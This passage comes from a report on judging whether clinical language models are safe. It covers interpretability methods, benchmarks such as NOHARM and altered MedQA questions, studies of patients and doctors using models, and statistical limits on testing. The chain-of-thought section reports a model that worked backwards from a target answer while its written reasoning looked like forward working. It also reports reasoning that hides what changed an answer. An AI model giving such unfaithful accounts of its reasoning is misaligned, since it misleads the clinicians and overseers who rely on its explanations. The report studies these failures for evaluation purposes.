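Part of the problem may be that autoencoders have too few features for all the subjects in ordinary text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on medical text rebuild the model's activity better than those trained on broad text, which use up their limited features on common, general patterns. This is a promising way to reduce the unexplained remainder, and hospitals need only the medical part explained. But accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee the right features, as the combined feature for pregnancy and high blood pressure illustrates.

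The unexplained part matters more to an assessor than to a researcher. A researcher can show that a model is able to carry out an intermediate step by finding one good example, but an assessor who wants to rule out a dangerous dose has to know that nothing in the unexplained part produces it. Lindsey and colleagues say that if they searched a model with their method and found no dangerous behaviour, they would count that as only very modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed it.

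### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts used tricks that did not appear in the training prompts. The researchers expected a probe that relied on a few autoencoder features to work better on new prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

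Instead, ordinary linear probes, which use all of the model's intermediate values at a layer, were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Even an ordinary probe did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the values, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information. These results and similar findings elsewhere led the team to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

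The linear probe, which outperformed the autoencoders, also reads the model's internal activity, so the experiment is evidence against autoencoders but not against looking inside models. However, a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. A hospital could train one to recognise questions about overdoses, but not to find a hazard that nobody had thought of. Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring puzzling failures. They used theirs to discover that the harmless and harmful training prompts differed in accidental details of format, such as whether they ended in brackets. An autoencoder might similarly show that a probe for dangerous prescriptions had only learned the layout of one hospital's forms.

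Some Google DeepMind researchers continued to pursue the wider approach. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, they worked with Anthropic and three other organisations to replicate and extend the research on attribution graphs.

### Several explanations for one answer

Two mechanisms could explain why a model asks the pregnant woman about her vision, and both give the same answer on her note. Her symptoms might activate a representation of preeclampsia, which then activates representations of its other symptoms. Or each of her symptoms might separately raise the probability of "visual disturbances", without an intermediate representation of the diagnosis.

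*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that the type of transcoder behind these graphs can fail to distinguish the two. In a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder could replace a chain of steps with a sum of direct connections, which gave the same outputs but the wrong explanation. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where different types of transcoder sometimes suggested sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

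Experiments on the original model can narrow the choice. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the answer, which would be surprising if the symptoms affected it only through direct connections. Such experiments work best across a small number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model for a prompt responded much as the original did one layer after a change, but that the differences grew considerably over later layers.

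More than one explanation may also be true. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so it still got the size about right. A model that adds up doses in this way could get either the last digit or the approximate size wrong, and an account that described only one path would miss possible faults in the others.

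### How hard it is to check a network completely

An assessor might ask for a proof that a network never gives a certain dangerous output. According to complexity theory, a general method is unlikely to provide one quickly. The meningitis neuron could compute AND or OR, depending on its threshold. A neuron with one input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5 computes NOT, because it outputs 1 only if its input is 0. You can combine these neurons into a network that computes any logical formula, with roughly one neuron for each AND, OR and NOT.

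A program that could always determine whether such a network ever raises the alarm could also determine whether any given logical formula can be true. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem for formulas is as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trying every input is feasible for 30 yes-or-no findings, which have about a billion combinations, but not for 300, which have about 2 × 10^90.

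Circuits run into the same difficulty. Suppose a researcher proposes that the network never raises the alarm, the simplest possible account of it. This account is correct for every input only if the formula can never be true, so checking it is as hard as the original problem. Searching for a small circuit adds to the work. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, pruning left 55 nodes, which have about 36 quadrillion possible subsets.

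These results concern the worst case, the hardest networks anyone could construct, and don't show that training produces such networks. Chip designers routinely solve logical formulas with many thousands of variables, because the formulas that arise in practice have a structure that their software can exploit. An assessor can also still check a narrower claim, such as whether a model ever recommends the usual dose of methotrexate in one particular note for any whole-number creatinine value (a blood measure of kidney function) from 50 to 1,000. This takes 951 runs of the model, one for each value.

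The difficulty also applies to establishing the same guarantee by testing, so it gives no reason to prefer tests to an analysis of the weights. A proof also requires an exact definition of the dangerous output, which is possible for a numerical rule such as "never recommend more than 25 mg a week" but not for "never give misleading advice".

### The chain of thought as an explanation

A chain of thought looks like a much cheaper account of a model's answer, since anybody can read it. It is faithful if the steps it describes are the ones that produced the answer. To measure this, an evaluator can add a hint to a question and look at the cases in which the hint changes the answer:

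faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose chain mentions the hint) / (all answers that the hint changed).

Suppose an evaluator adds the remark that a senior consultant favours option C to 200 questions, and 40 answers change to C. If the remark appears in the chain of thought in 12 of those 40 cases, the disclosure rate is 30 per cent. In the other 28, the medical reasons given may sound convincing but leave out what changed the answer. The rate covers only the influences that the evaluator planted, so a high rate would not show that the chains of thought are complete.

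Lindsey and colleagues observed unfaithful reasoning in a model's internal computation. In one case from 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a target answer, and the attribution graph showed that the model worked backwards from it to make up the value of an intermediate step. Its written calculation nevertheless looked like ordinary forward working. They conclude that relying on written reasoning in medicine may not be acceptable, because it often misrepresents what a model does internally.

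The 2026 results support the same conclusion, although they don't measure chains of thought directly. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, the models' stated grades did not convey the order of the evidence, but the probes could partly recover it. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "leverage" and "panic" in the lens during safety evaluations, even when the model's output expressed nothing of the kind explicitly.

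How far to trust a chain of thought depends partly on the task. To follow a very long log of bed swaps, a model probably has to write down the arrangements and use them to compute the answer. An evaluator can check this by changing one arrangement and seeing whether the final answer changes accordingly. The question about methotrexate and kidney function needs few steps, so the model could reach an answer before writing any reasons, and the reasons might not affect it.

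### Whether the account predicts new cases

An account of a model's weights is useful for prediction if it makes forecasts of the model's behaviour on new cases more accurate than forecasts based on past behaviour alone. An assessor could test this with two forecasters. One sees only earlier questions and the model's answers, while the other also sees the account of the weights. Both predict the model's answers to several hundred new notes before anyone runs the model on them. If the second forecaster is no more accurate, the account has added nothing to the assessment, though it may still interest researchers.

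The existing studies come close to this test but do not carry it out. The experiments with suppressed features show that graphs can predict the effects of changes inside a model, but a hospital needs to know the effects of a change in the patient. Smith and colleagues used new kinds of prompts, but their probes predicted whether the prompt was harmful, not what the model would answer. Tayebi Arasteh's comparison of internal information with a word classifier has the right form, and the word classifier did better, but the aim was to predict evidence grades.

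Lindsey and colleagues' work on invented facts does support a prediction about behaviour from a model's internal features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he had not written. When they asked about a less famous researcher, it responded that it could not name a paper with confidence. The mechanism suggests that the model will invent more about names that appear often in its training data than about names that never appear there. This is the reverse of what we would expect if errors became steadily more common as subjects became more obscure. A hospital would therefore need to check the model's answers about rare interactions of common drugs with particular care.

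For the pregnant woman, by contrast, the graph adds little. It implies that removing the pregnancy from the note should change the answer more than removing the headache, but any doctor would guess the same without seeing the graph. An account is worth producing only if its predictions differ from such guesses and turn out to be right.

Suppose a model has passed a test in which every note about methotrexate used the words "kidney failure". An analyst examines its weights and finds that its warning about the drug depends on a feature that responds to those words but hardly at all to a high creatinine value. The analyst would predict that the warning disappears when a note gives only the laboratory result. Someone who had seen only the test answers would have no reason to expect this. The hospital could test the prediction by rewriting twenty of the notes to give the creatinine value instead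 of the diagnosis.

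## The view that behaviour must be tested on each clinical task

The hospital learns whether the analyst's prediction was right by running the model on twenty rewritten notes. Some researchers would start with such tests and skip the predictions. The architecture doesn't determine how a model will answer a particular question, a scaling curve forecasts only an average, and attribution graphs explain only some of a model's answers. On this view, a hospital can find out what a model will do only by watching it do the intended work with the people who will use it.

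Medicine already treats new drugs this way. A chemist may have good reasons to expect a compound to lower blood pressure, but doctors don't prescribe it until trials have shown what it does in patients. A researcher quoted by the Oxford Internet Institute in 2026 draws the same comparison and argues that AI systems for healthcare need rigorous testing with diverse, real users.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels of evaluation, the second closer to real work. In a model-level evaluation, evaluators run the model alone on a fixed set of questions to learn whether its answers are plausible. In a workflow-level evaluation, they compare usual care with care in which clinicians or patients use the model, and record decisions, delays and harm to patients. Patil and colleagues want evidence from both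 levels before anyone gives a system more independence, because a model that does well alone may not help the people who use it.

### How a clinical benchmark is built and scored

The simplest medical benchmarks consist of exam questions. MedQA, a widely used one, measures a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Treatment advice is harder to score because a good plan contains several actions, and leaving one out can be worse than adding an unnecessary one.

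In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for such plans, and they extended it in 2026. They started from 4,356 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three doctors picked 149 promising cases and altered the details to protect the patients. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten specialties. To find out what a model might recommend, the researchers had eight language models propose good and bad actions for every case, and merged the 17,278 proposals into 4,249 distinct actions.

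Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that a good plan includes the action, and a rating of 3 or less means that it doesn't. The further the rating is from 5, the worse the potential harm of getting the action wrong. Mild errors have a weight of 1, moderate ones 8 and severe ones 24, and an error counts as severe only if all three doctors agreed. The score combines two fractions:

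precision = (weight of the appropriate actions recommended) / (weight of all rated actions recommended)

recall = (weight of the appropriate actions recommended) / (weight of all appropriate actions)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a patient on methotrexate has failing kidneys. The plan should stop the drug (weight 24), order a blood count (8), arrange a follow-up visit (1) and explain the warning signs (1). A model recommends everything except stopping the drug, and adds a needless X-ray with a weight of 1. Its precision is 10/11, or 0.91, but its recall is only 10/34, or 0.29, and its score is 0.44. If every action had the same weight, the score would be 0.75. The weighted score is lower because the omission that could kill the patient counts most.

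Doctors can't read every answer from dozens of models, so Wu and colleagues use another language model as the grader. It lists the actions in each answer and matches them to the rated actions. On 1,410 labels, its agreement with doctors (weighted Cohen's kappa) was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the doctors. However, the grader often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it.

### Why success on one task may not carry over

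A model can be good at naming a patient's likely illness but poor at deciding how urgently the patient needs care, even though the two tasks are closely related for a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested three models on both tasks using ten written scenarios, collecting 60 answers per scenario from each model.

| Model | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
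|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |

Naming conditions was easier partly because any one relevant condition counted as a success, while only one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, was right. But lenient scoring doesn't explain why Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions and the worst at choosing the level of care. On these ten scenarios, an assessor who compared the models only on naming conditions would have picked Llama 3.

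Tasks also differ in how much information the model receives. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that a doctor seeing a new patient has to ask about symptoms and order tests, whereas an exam question supplies the findings. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's complaint and a finished case the "preformulation gap". For example, an exam question might describe a 58-year-old man who takes methotrexate and has mouth ulcers and high creatinine. The man might write only that his mouth is sore and ask which mouthwash to buy. A model that recognises methotrexate poisoning in the exam question may still recommend a mouthwash unless it asks what medicines he takes.

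Current models also do better at some stages of a case than at others. Patil and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which leading models were better at final diagnosis and management than at listing possible diagnoses early on, when much was still uncertain. An examination that tests mainly final diagnoses would not reveal this weakness.

### Exam questions without the familiar answer

A model can do well in an exam by reasoning about the patient or by having learned which answers usually go with which descriptions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked the altered questions, 68 remained in which the new option was correct. In one, the original answer was "Reassurance". A model that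 understood that the patient needed only reassurance should have rejected all the remaining treatments.

The researchers compared six models' answers to the same 68 questions before and after asking them to reason step by step. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Correct on original questions | Correct on altered questions | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 points |
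| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 points |

The accuracy of the other three fell by between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns, but the altered questions may also be harder. A model can answer an original question by finding the best option, whereas the altered version requires it to rule out every other option. The study did not compare the models with doctors, who might also do worse on the altered questions, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from the added difficulty.

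Under either explanation, the original score gave an assessor little indication of what would happen once the expected answer was missing. The right answer can also be missing in a hospital, when software gives a model a list of treatments to choose from and none of them suits the patient.

The gap has probably narrowed since, because most current models reason at length before answering. The two models in the study designed to do this, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. The 2025 results can't show how far the gap has narrowed, and the study had so few questions that even DeepSeek-R1's drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

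### Patient messages in different words

Patients make typing errors, write in capitals or exaggerate, and a doctor would try to look past this to the symptoms. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same, using 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. It tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised in medicine.

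The researchers changed each text in nine ways that should not affect the advice. They added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put everything in capitals or lower case, and made the language more uncertain or more colourful. They also swapped or removed the patient's gender, after excluding illnesses for which gender matters. For every answer, they recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a further clinical resource.

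Because of sampling, a model may give different advice even when it receives the same message twice. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore measured

effect of the wording = (share of advice that changes with the new wording) − (share that changes when the original is repeated).

Suppose that advice about managing at home changes for 12 of 100 patients when the model is given the same message again, and for 20 when the message is in capitals. The effect of the capitals is then 8 percentage points. The table gives some of the measured effects on this advice, averaged over the four models. The last column covers cases where the model switched to advising home care although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more than that.

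| Change to the message | Any change in advice | Change to home care | Wrong change to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, so a patient who described her pain dramatically was more likely to be told she could stay at home. When the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models also made about 7 per cent more errors for female patients than for male ones.

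Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, even though wrong advice to stay at home became more common. An assessor who compared only average scores would have missed the increase in wrong advice. In a separate test on 1,333 diagnostic cases, accuracy did fall, by 7.5 points when the model read a complete description and by 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns. Holding a conversation therefore made little difference to the size of the fall.

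Some of the measured effect may come from the method. A small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages when the change concerned tone or gender, and sorted the answers into yes and no. The researchers checked its work by hand, but they plan to repeat the study with changes and judgements made by people. They had clinicians' verdicts for only 80 per cent of the cancer cases and 60 per cent of the forum questions.

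Newer models are still sensitive to how someone presents a case. For every case in NOHARM, specialists chose ten changes, such as an additional past illness, that should not alter the recommendations. All the models, including those from 2026, did worse on these variants. Scores fell less for clinical tools that search medical references before answering than for general models. These changes concern the content of the case rather than the patient's style, so the results can't be compared directly with those of Gourabathina and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also plot each model's worst score as the number of variants grows, but that score would fall somewhat by chance alone.

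### Members of the public with a model

*CARE-Bench* (2026) reports a 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Bean and colleagues tested how well this works in a study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of the ten scenarios described above, imagined being the patient, and had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the three models or to a control group, which could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. Each group gave 600 responses.

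Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 94.9 per cent for the models alone. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. Model users identified the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, no better than the control group, while the models alone did so in 56.3 per cent.

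The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases when talking with participants. Often the models had not received the facts they needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that participants gave incomplete information at the start of 16, and supplied more later in only 7 of those.

Participants also struggled to pick out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0 per cent of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were right, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the suggestions. Here too, wording affected the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to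 lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a test without human participants could have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions about a condition while the people using it scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to behave like a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people. Their success on a scenario was also unrelated to how well real people had done on it, so the simulation could not have shown which scenarios people would find difficult.

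The participants were not ill, and people who are frightened or in pain might behave differently. The models in the study were also old by 2026, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. A newer model may ask more questions before it gives advice, which would address one of the two losses but would not necessarily help people choose between a right suggestion and a wrong one.

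Evidence on newer systems for the public is disputed. According to *CARE-Bench*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on written cases in 2026. It recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases suitable for home care. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) attributes these failures to the test, which made the system choose from four lettered options and kept it from asking clarifying questions. If this is right, an exam-style test can make a system look more dangerous than it is, just as MedQA made the models in the British study look more helpful than they were. Neither result settles how well patients do with ChatGPT Health, because the cases were written descriptions.

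### Potential harm and help for doctors

The main NOHARM results cover 20 language models, most of them recent, and four clinical tools that search medical references. Following the advice exactly as written could have caused severe harm in 2.9 per cent of cases with the best system and 24.6 per cent with the worst. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a doctor to catch because a plan with a missing test looks much like a complete one.

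Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. Even the worst model was therefore safer than no advice, which matters to patients who wait months for a specialist. The percentages are not rates of actual injury. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and a doctor would normally review the advice before acting on it.

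To test whether such advice helps, the researchers ran a randomised study with 101 American doctors who were not specialists in the relevant fields. Each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 (a 2026 model from OpenAI) and two with any resource they liked. The doctors scored higher when they had access to AI, and the difference was larger among those who used it. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because the doctors who chose to use AI may have differed in skill from the others.

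Yet the doctors with AI scored lower than leading models did alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Plans that combined all its recommendations with the doctors' own would have scored higher than either the doctors' actual plans or GPT-5.4's answers to the doctors. The doctors' recommendations therefore included good ones that the model's lacked, and vice versa.

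The gap in performance between a model alone and a model in use remained in 2026, but this time the model helped its users. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why. The British participants were members of the public who had to recognise common illnesses with 2024 models, while the American doctors wrote management plans with a much newer one. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it rewards complete plans and doctors may not write down routine advice. No patient received treatment based on these plans.

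Earlier trials with doctors also gave different results for different tasks. Patil and colleagues describe two randomised trials of GPT-4. In one, access to the model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, but in the other it improved their management decisions. They also report early studies in which software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes appeared to reduce the burden of paperwork. A hospital could not have inferred any one of these results from the others. Patil and colleagues add that many studies of clinical models come from a single site, measure user satisfaction instead of patients' health, or depend on funding from the companies that sell the products.

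### The case for general benchmarks

Those who trust general benchmarks can reply that separate tests for every task are slow and largely unnecessary. A model that is better at one task is usually better at others, and an odd phrase or a missing option should affect stronger models less. Results from earlier sections partly support this reply. For example, Liu and colleagues predicted scores on several benchmarks fairly well from only a model's size and its training text.

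Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that newer models' advice on preventive care agreed markedly better with official American recommendations than older models' advice did. The remaining differences arose mainly because the models tended not to make definite statements. Some ways of phrasing the instructions increased agreement further.

The results on the altered exam questions fit the reply quite well. Across the six models, those that did better on the original questions generally did better on the altered ones, with a correlation of 0.87 between the numbers of correct answers, calculated from the published counts. But DeepSeek-R1 and one other model both answered 63 of the original questions correctly, while on the altered ones DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 correctly and the other only 40. The original scores would not have helped a buyer choose between these two models.

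When the messages were reworded, average accuracy stayed the same but wrong advice to stay at home became more common. A stronger model might well make fewer of these errors, but its average score on a general benchmark would not show how many. Bean and colleagues found that models' MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with how well members of the public did when using them. They compared only three models, all of them capable, so their study doesn't rule out a correlation across a wider range. It does show that a score well above the pass mark does not guarantee that people will benefit.

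NOHARM provides the best support for the reply. Wu and colleagues have published 30 per cent of the cases and keep the rest private, and models' scores on the two parts correlate at 0.95, so results carry over very well to new cases of the same kind. They carry over less well to other benchmarks, which is a serious difficulty for the reply. In NOHARM the best clinical search tools did better than the best general models, but a 2026 paper by Vishwanath and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, states the opposite finding in its title. The ranking of the products seems to depend on the benchmark.

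General scores are useful for shortlisting models. A hospital can reasonably leave out a model that fails ordinary medical questions, since it is unlikely to do well on harder work. Patil and colleagues accept benchmarks as a coarse screen at most. Once every candidate scores above 90 per cent, as leading models now do on licensing questions, the remaining differences between them may lie in things the benchmark doesn't measure.

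### What a test result supports

A test supports a claim about a particular version of a model, on a particular task, with particular users. The version includes the instructions the software gives the model. In NOHARM, an instruction to be thorough raised the scores of general models but lowered those of the clinical search tools, which already had carefully written instructions. If a supplier changes the instructions after the test, the hospital has an untested product, even if the weights are the same.

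Published studies often don't fully identify the model they tested. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies of health advice from chatbots, identified through a search in October 2023. Only one study fully described the version of the model, and none gave a comprehensive description that included settings such as the temperature. A hospital that reads one of the other 136 can't tell whether the results apply to the model it is being offered.

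The task has to be narrow enough for the test cases to represent it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that psychiatric cases remain underrepresented in studies of chatbots' health advice. A hospital that wants a model for its mental health line therefore can't rely on a good result from general emergency cases. It would have to collect messages like those its own callers send, including vague and misspelled ones.

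Suppose the hospital's pharmacists use a model to check methotrexate prescriptions, and in a trial on 300 notes it warns them about every dangerous dose. The hospital has good grounds for letting these pharmacists use this version of the model for this purpose. It has much weaker grounds for letting them use the model for lithium, another drug that can build up when the kidneys fail, and hardly any for offering it to patients, who may not mention their kidney disease. Even for methotrexate, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the 300 notes contained a dangerous dose.

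## How much testing would be enough

Suppose the pharmacists' model flagged every dangerous dose in its 300 notes. If all 300 notes contained one, the hospital can be fairly confident that the model misses fewer than 1 in 100. If only 30 did, the hospital can be just as confident that the model misses fewer than about 1 in 10, but no better. The same calculation leads to the main objection to certifying a model by testing, which is that nobody can try every possible input, and the worst errors may be too rare to appear in any test a hospital could afford.

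### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and evaluators draw *n* test cases independently from the cases it will meet in use. The model gets through one case with probability 1 − *p*, and through all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The evaluators want to know how high *p* could be before a test without failures would be surprising, which by convention means less than 5 per cent likely. They solve

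(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If no failures occur in *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends it to surgeons for any *n* above 30. For example, a surgeon who has done 40 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a complication rate as high as 7.5 per cent.

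A clinical model that gets through 5,000 cases without a failure has an upper bound of 0.06 per cent, which leaves room for 600 failures in a million consultations. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases. If one failure occurs, the evaluators use the probability of at most one failure instead:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05.

The solution is about 4.7/*n*, and each further failure raises it again.

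| Failures in the test | Upper bound | Cases needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78,000 |

The hospital has to set the number of cases in advance. If it extends the test after every failure until the bound looks good enough, it gives the model extra chances to pass, and the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

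The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they miss half, a test with no recorded failures supports a bound of only 6/*n*. Reviewing also takes a long time. At two minutes per answer, a doctor would need 1,000 hours to check 30,000 answers.

The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the real rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds as cautious estimates may lead to worse decisions. Suppose an old model failed in 10 of 2,000 cases, a rate of 0.5 per cent, and a new one failed in none of 300. A hospital that compares the old model's rate with the new model's bound of 1 per cent will keep the old model, although nothing in the test suggests that the new one is worse.

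Combining several upper bounds also makes an estimate more cautious, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If three programs handle a prescription in turn and each has passed 3,000 test cases without a failure, their bounds of 0.1 per cent add up to 0.3 per cent. It is very unlikely that all three failure rates are that high. If the whole chain were tested on 3,000 prescriptions and passed them all, the bound would be 0.1 per cent.

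### A separate bound for each group of patients

The 30,000 clean cases put an upper bound on the average failure rate across the mix of patients tested. If 1 per cent of those patients are children, the test contains 300 children, and the upper bound on the failure rate for children is 1 per cent, a hundred times weaker than the overall bound.

To get a bound of 1 in 10,000 for each of 20 groups, the hospital needs 30,000 clean cases from every group, or 600,000 in all. That assumes it can choose whom to include. If it takes cases as they arrive and the smallest group makes up 1 per cent of them, it has to collect about 3 million.

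Even then, each of the 20 bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all 20, the evaluators can divide the 5 per cent equally among the 20 groups and solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.0025. This doubles the requirement to about 60,000 clean cases per group, or 1.2 million in total. A hospital would probably accept weaker bounds for most groups and require the strict ones only for patients whom an error could kill.

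### What engineers concluded about critical software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a critical system in a civil airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

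They calculate what an observer with no other knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing:

probability of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore one half. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, engineers would have to test for a billion hours, or 114,000 years. The same formula applies approximately to consultations. After 30,000 consultations without a failure, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be failure-free is one half, and the chance for the next million is about 3 per cent.

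An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can expect it to run longer without failure. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must have almost believed the program could achieve this before testing it. A developer's record is a weak reason for such a belief. If all *n* of its earlier products met the requirement, an observer with no other information should estimate the next one's chance of meeting it as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 6 in 7 after five successes.

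*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, reaches the same conclusion. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, seeing one failure would take over a million years of testing on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but take little time to test. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months instead of a million years. A clinical model is such a system, because a computer can run a year's questions in a night. But they add that testers must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. With a clinical model, the doctor spends the 1,000 hours on this checking.

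Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rare. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure gives confidence that it hasn't. A supplier that fine-tunes its model after each failure has a severe form of this problem, because fine-tuning on one subject can change answers on others.

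These arguments rule out claims of extreme reliability, but many clinical uses don't need such claims. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough for a moderately reliable robot to reduce the risk. If a hospital's pharmacists overlook 1 dangerous dose in 200, a model that misses no more than 1 in 1,000 would be a clear improvement. The hospital could show this by testing the model on 3,000 dangerous doses, provided it missed none.

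Safety authorities have not always waited for proof that software is reliable. According to *Design for Validation*, the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on software to fly, although the authority's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify that software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

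### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

A test usually records only whether each answer was good or bad. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how probable a bad answer is. A model that answers a question safely once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering it dangerously. Evaluators can estimate this chance by asking the question many times. If they are looking for one exact wording, they can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities.

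They then look at the riskiest questions. Let *Q* be the probability of a bad answer that only one question in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that roughly

−log *Q* = *c*/*n*^*k*,

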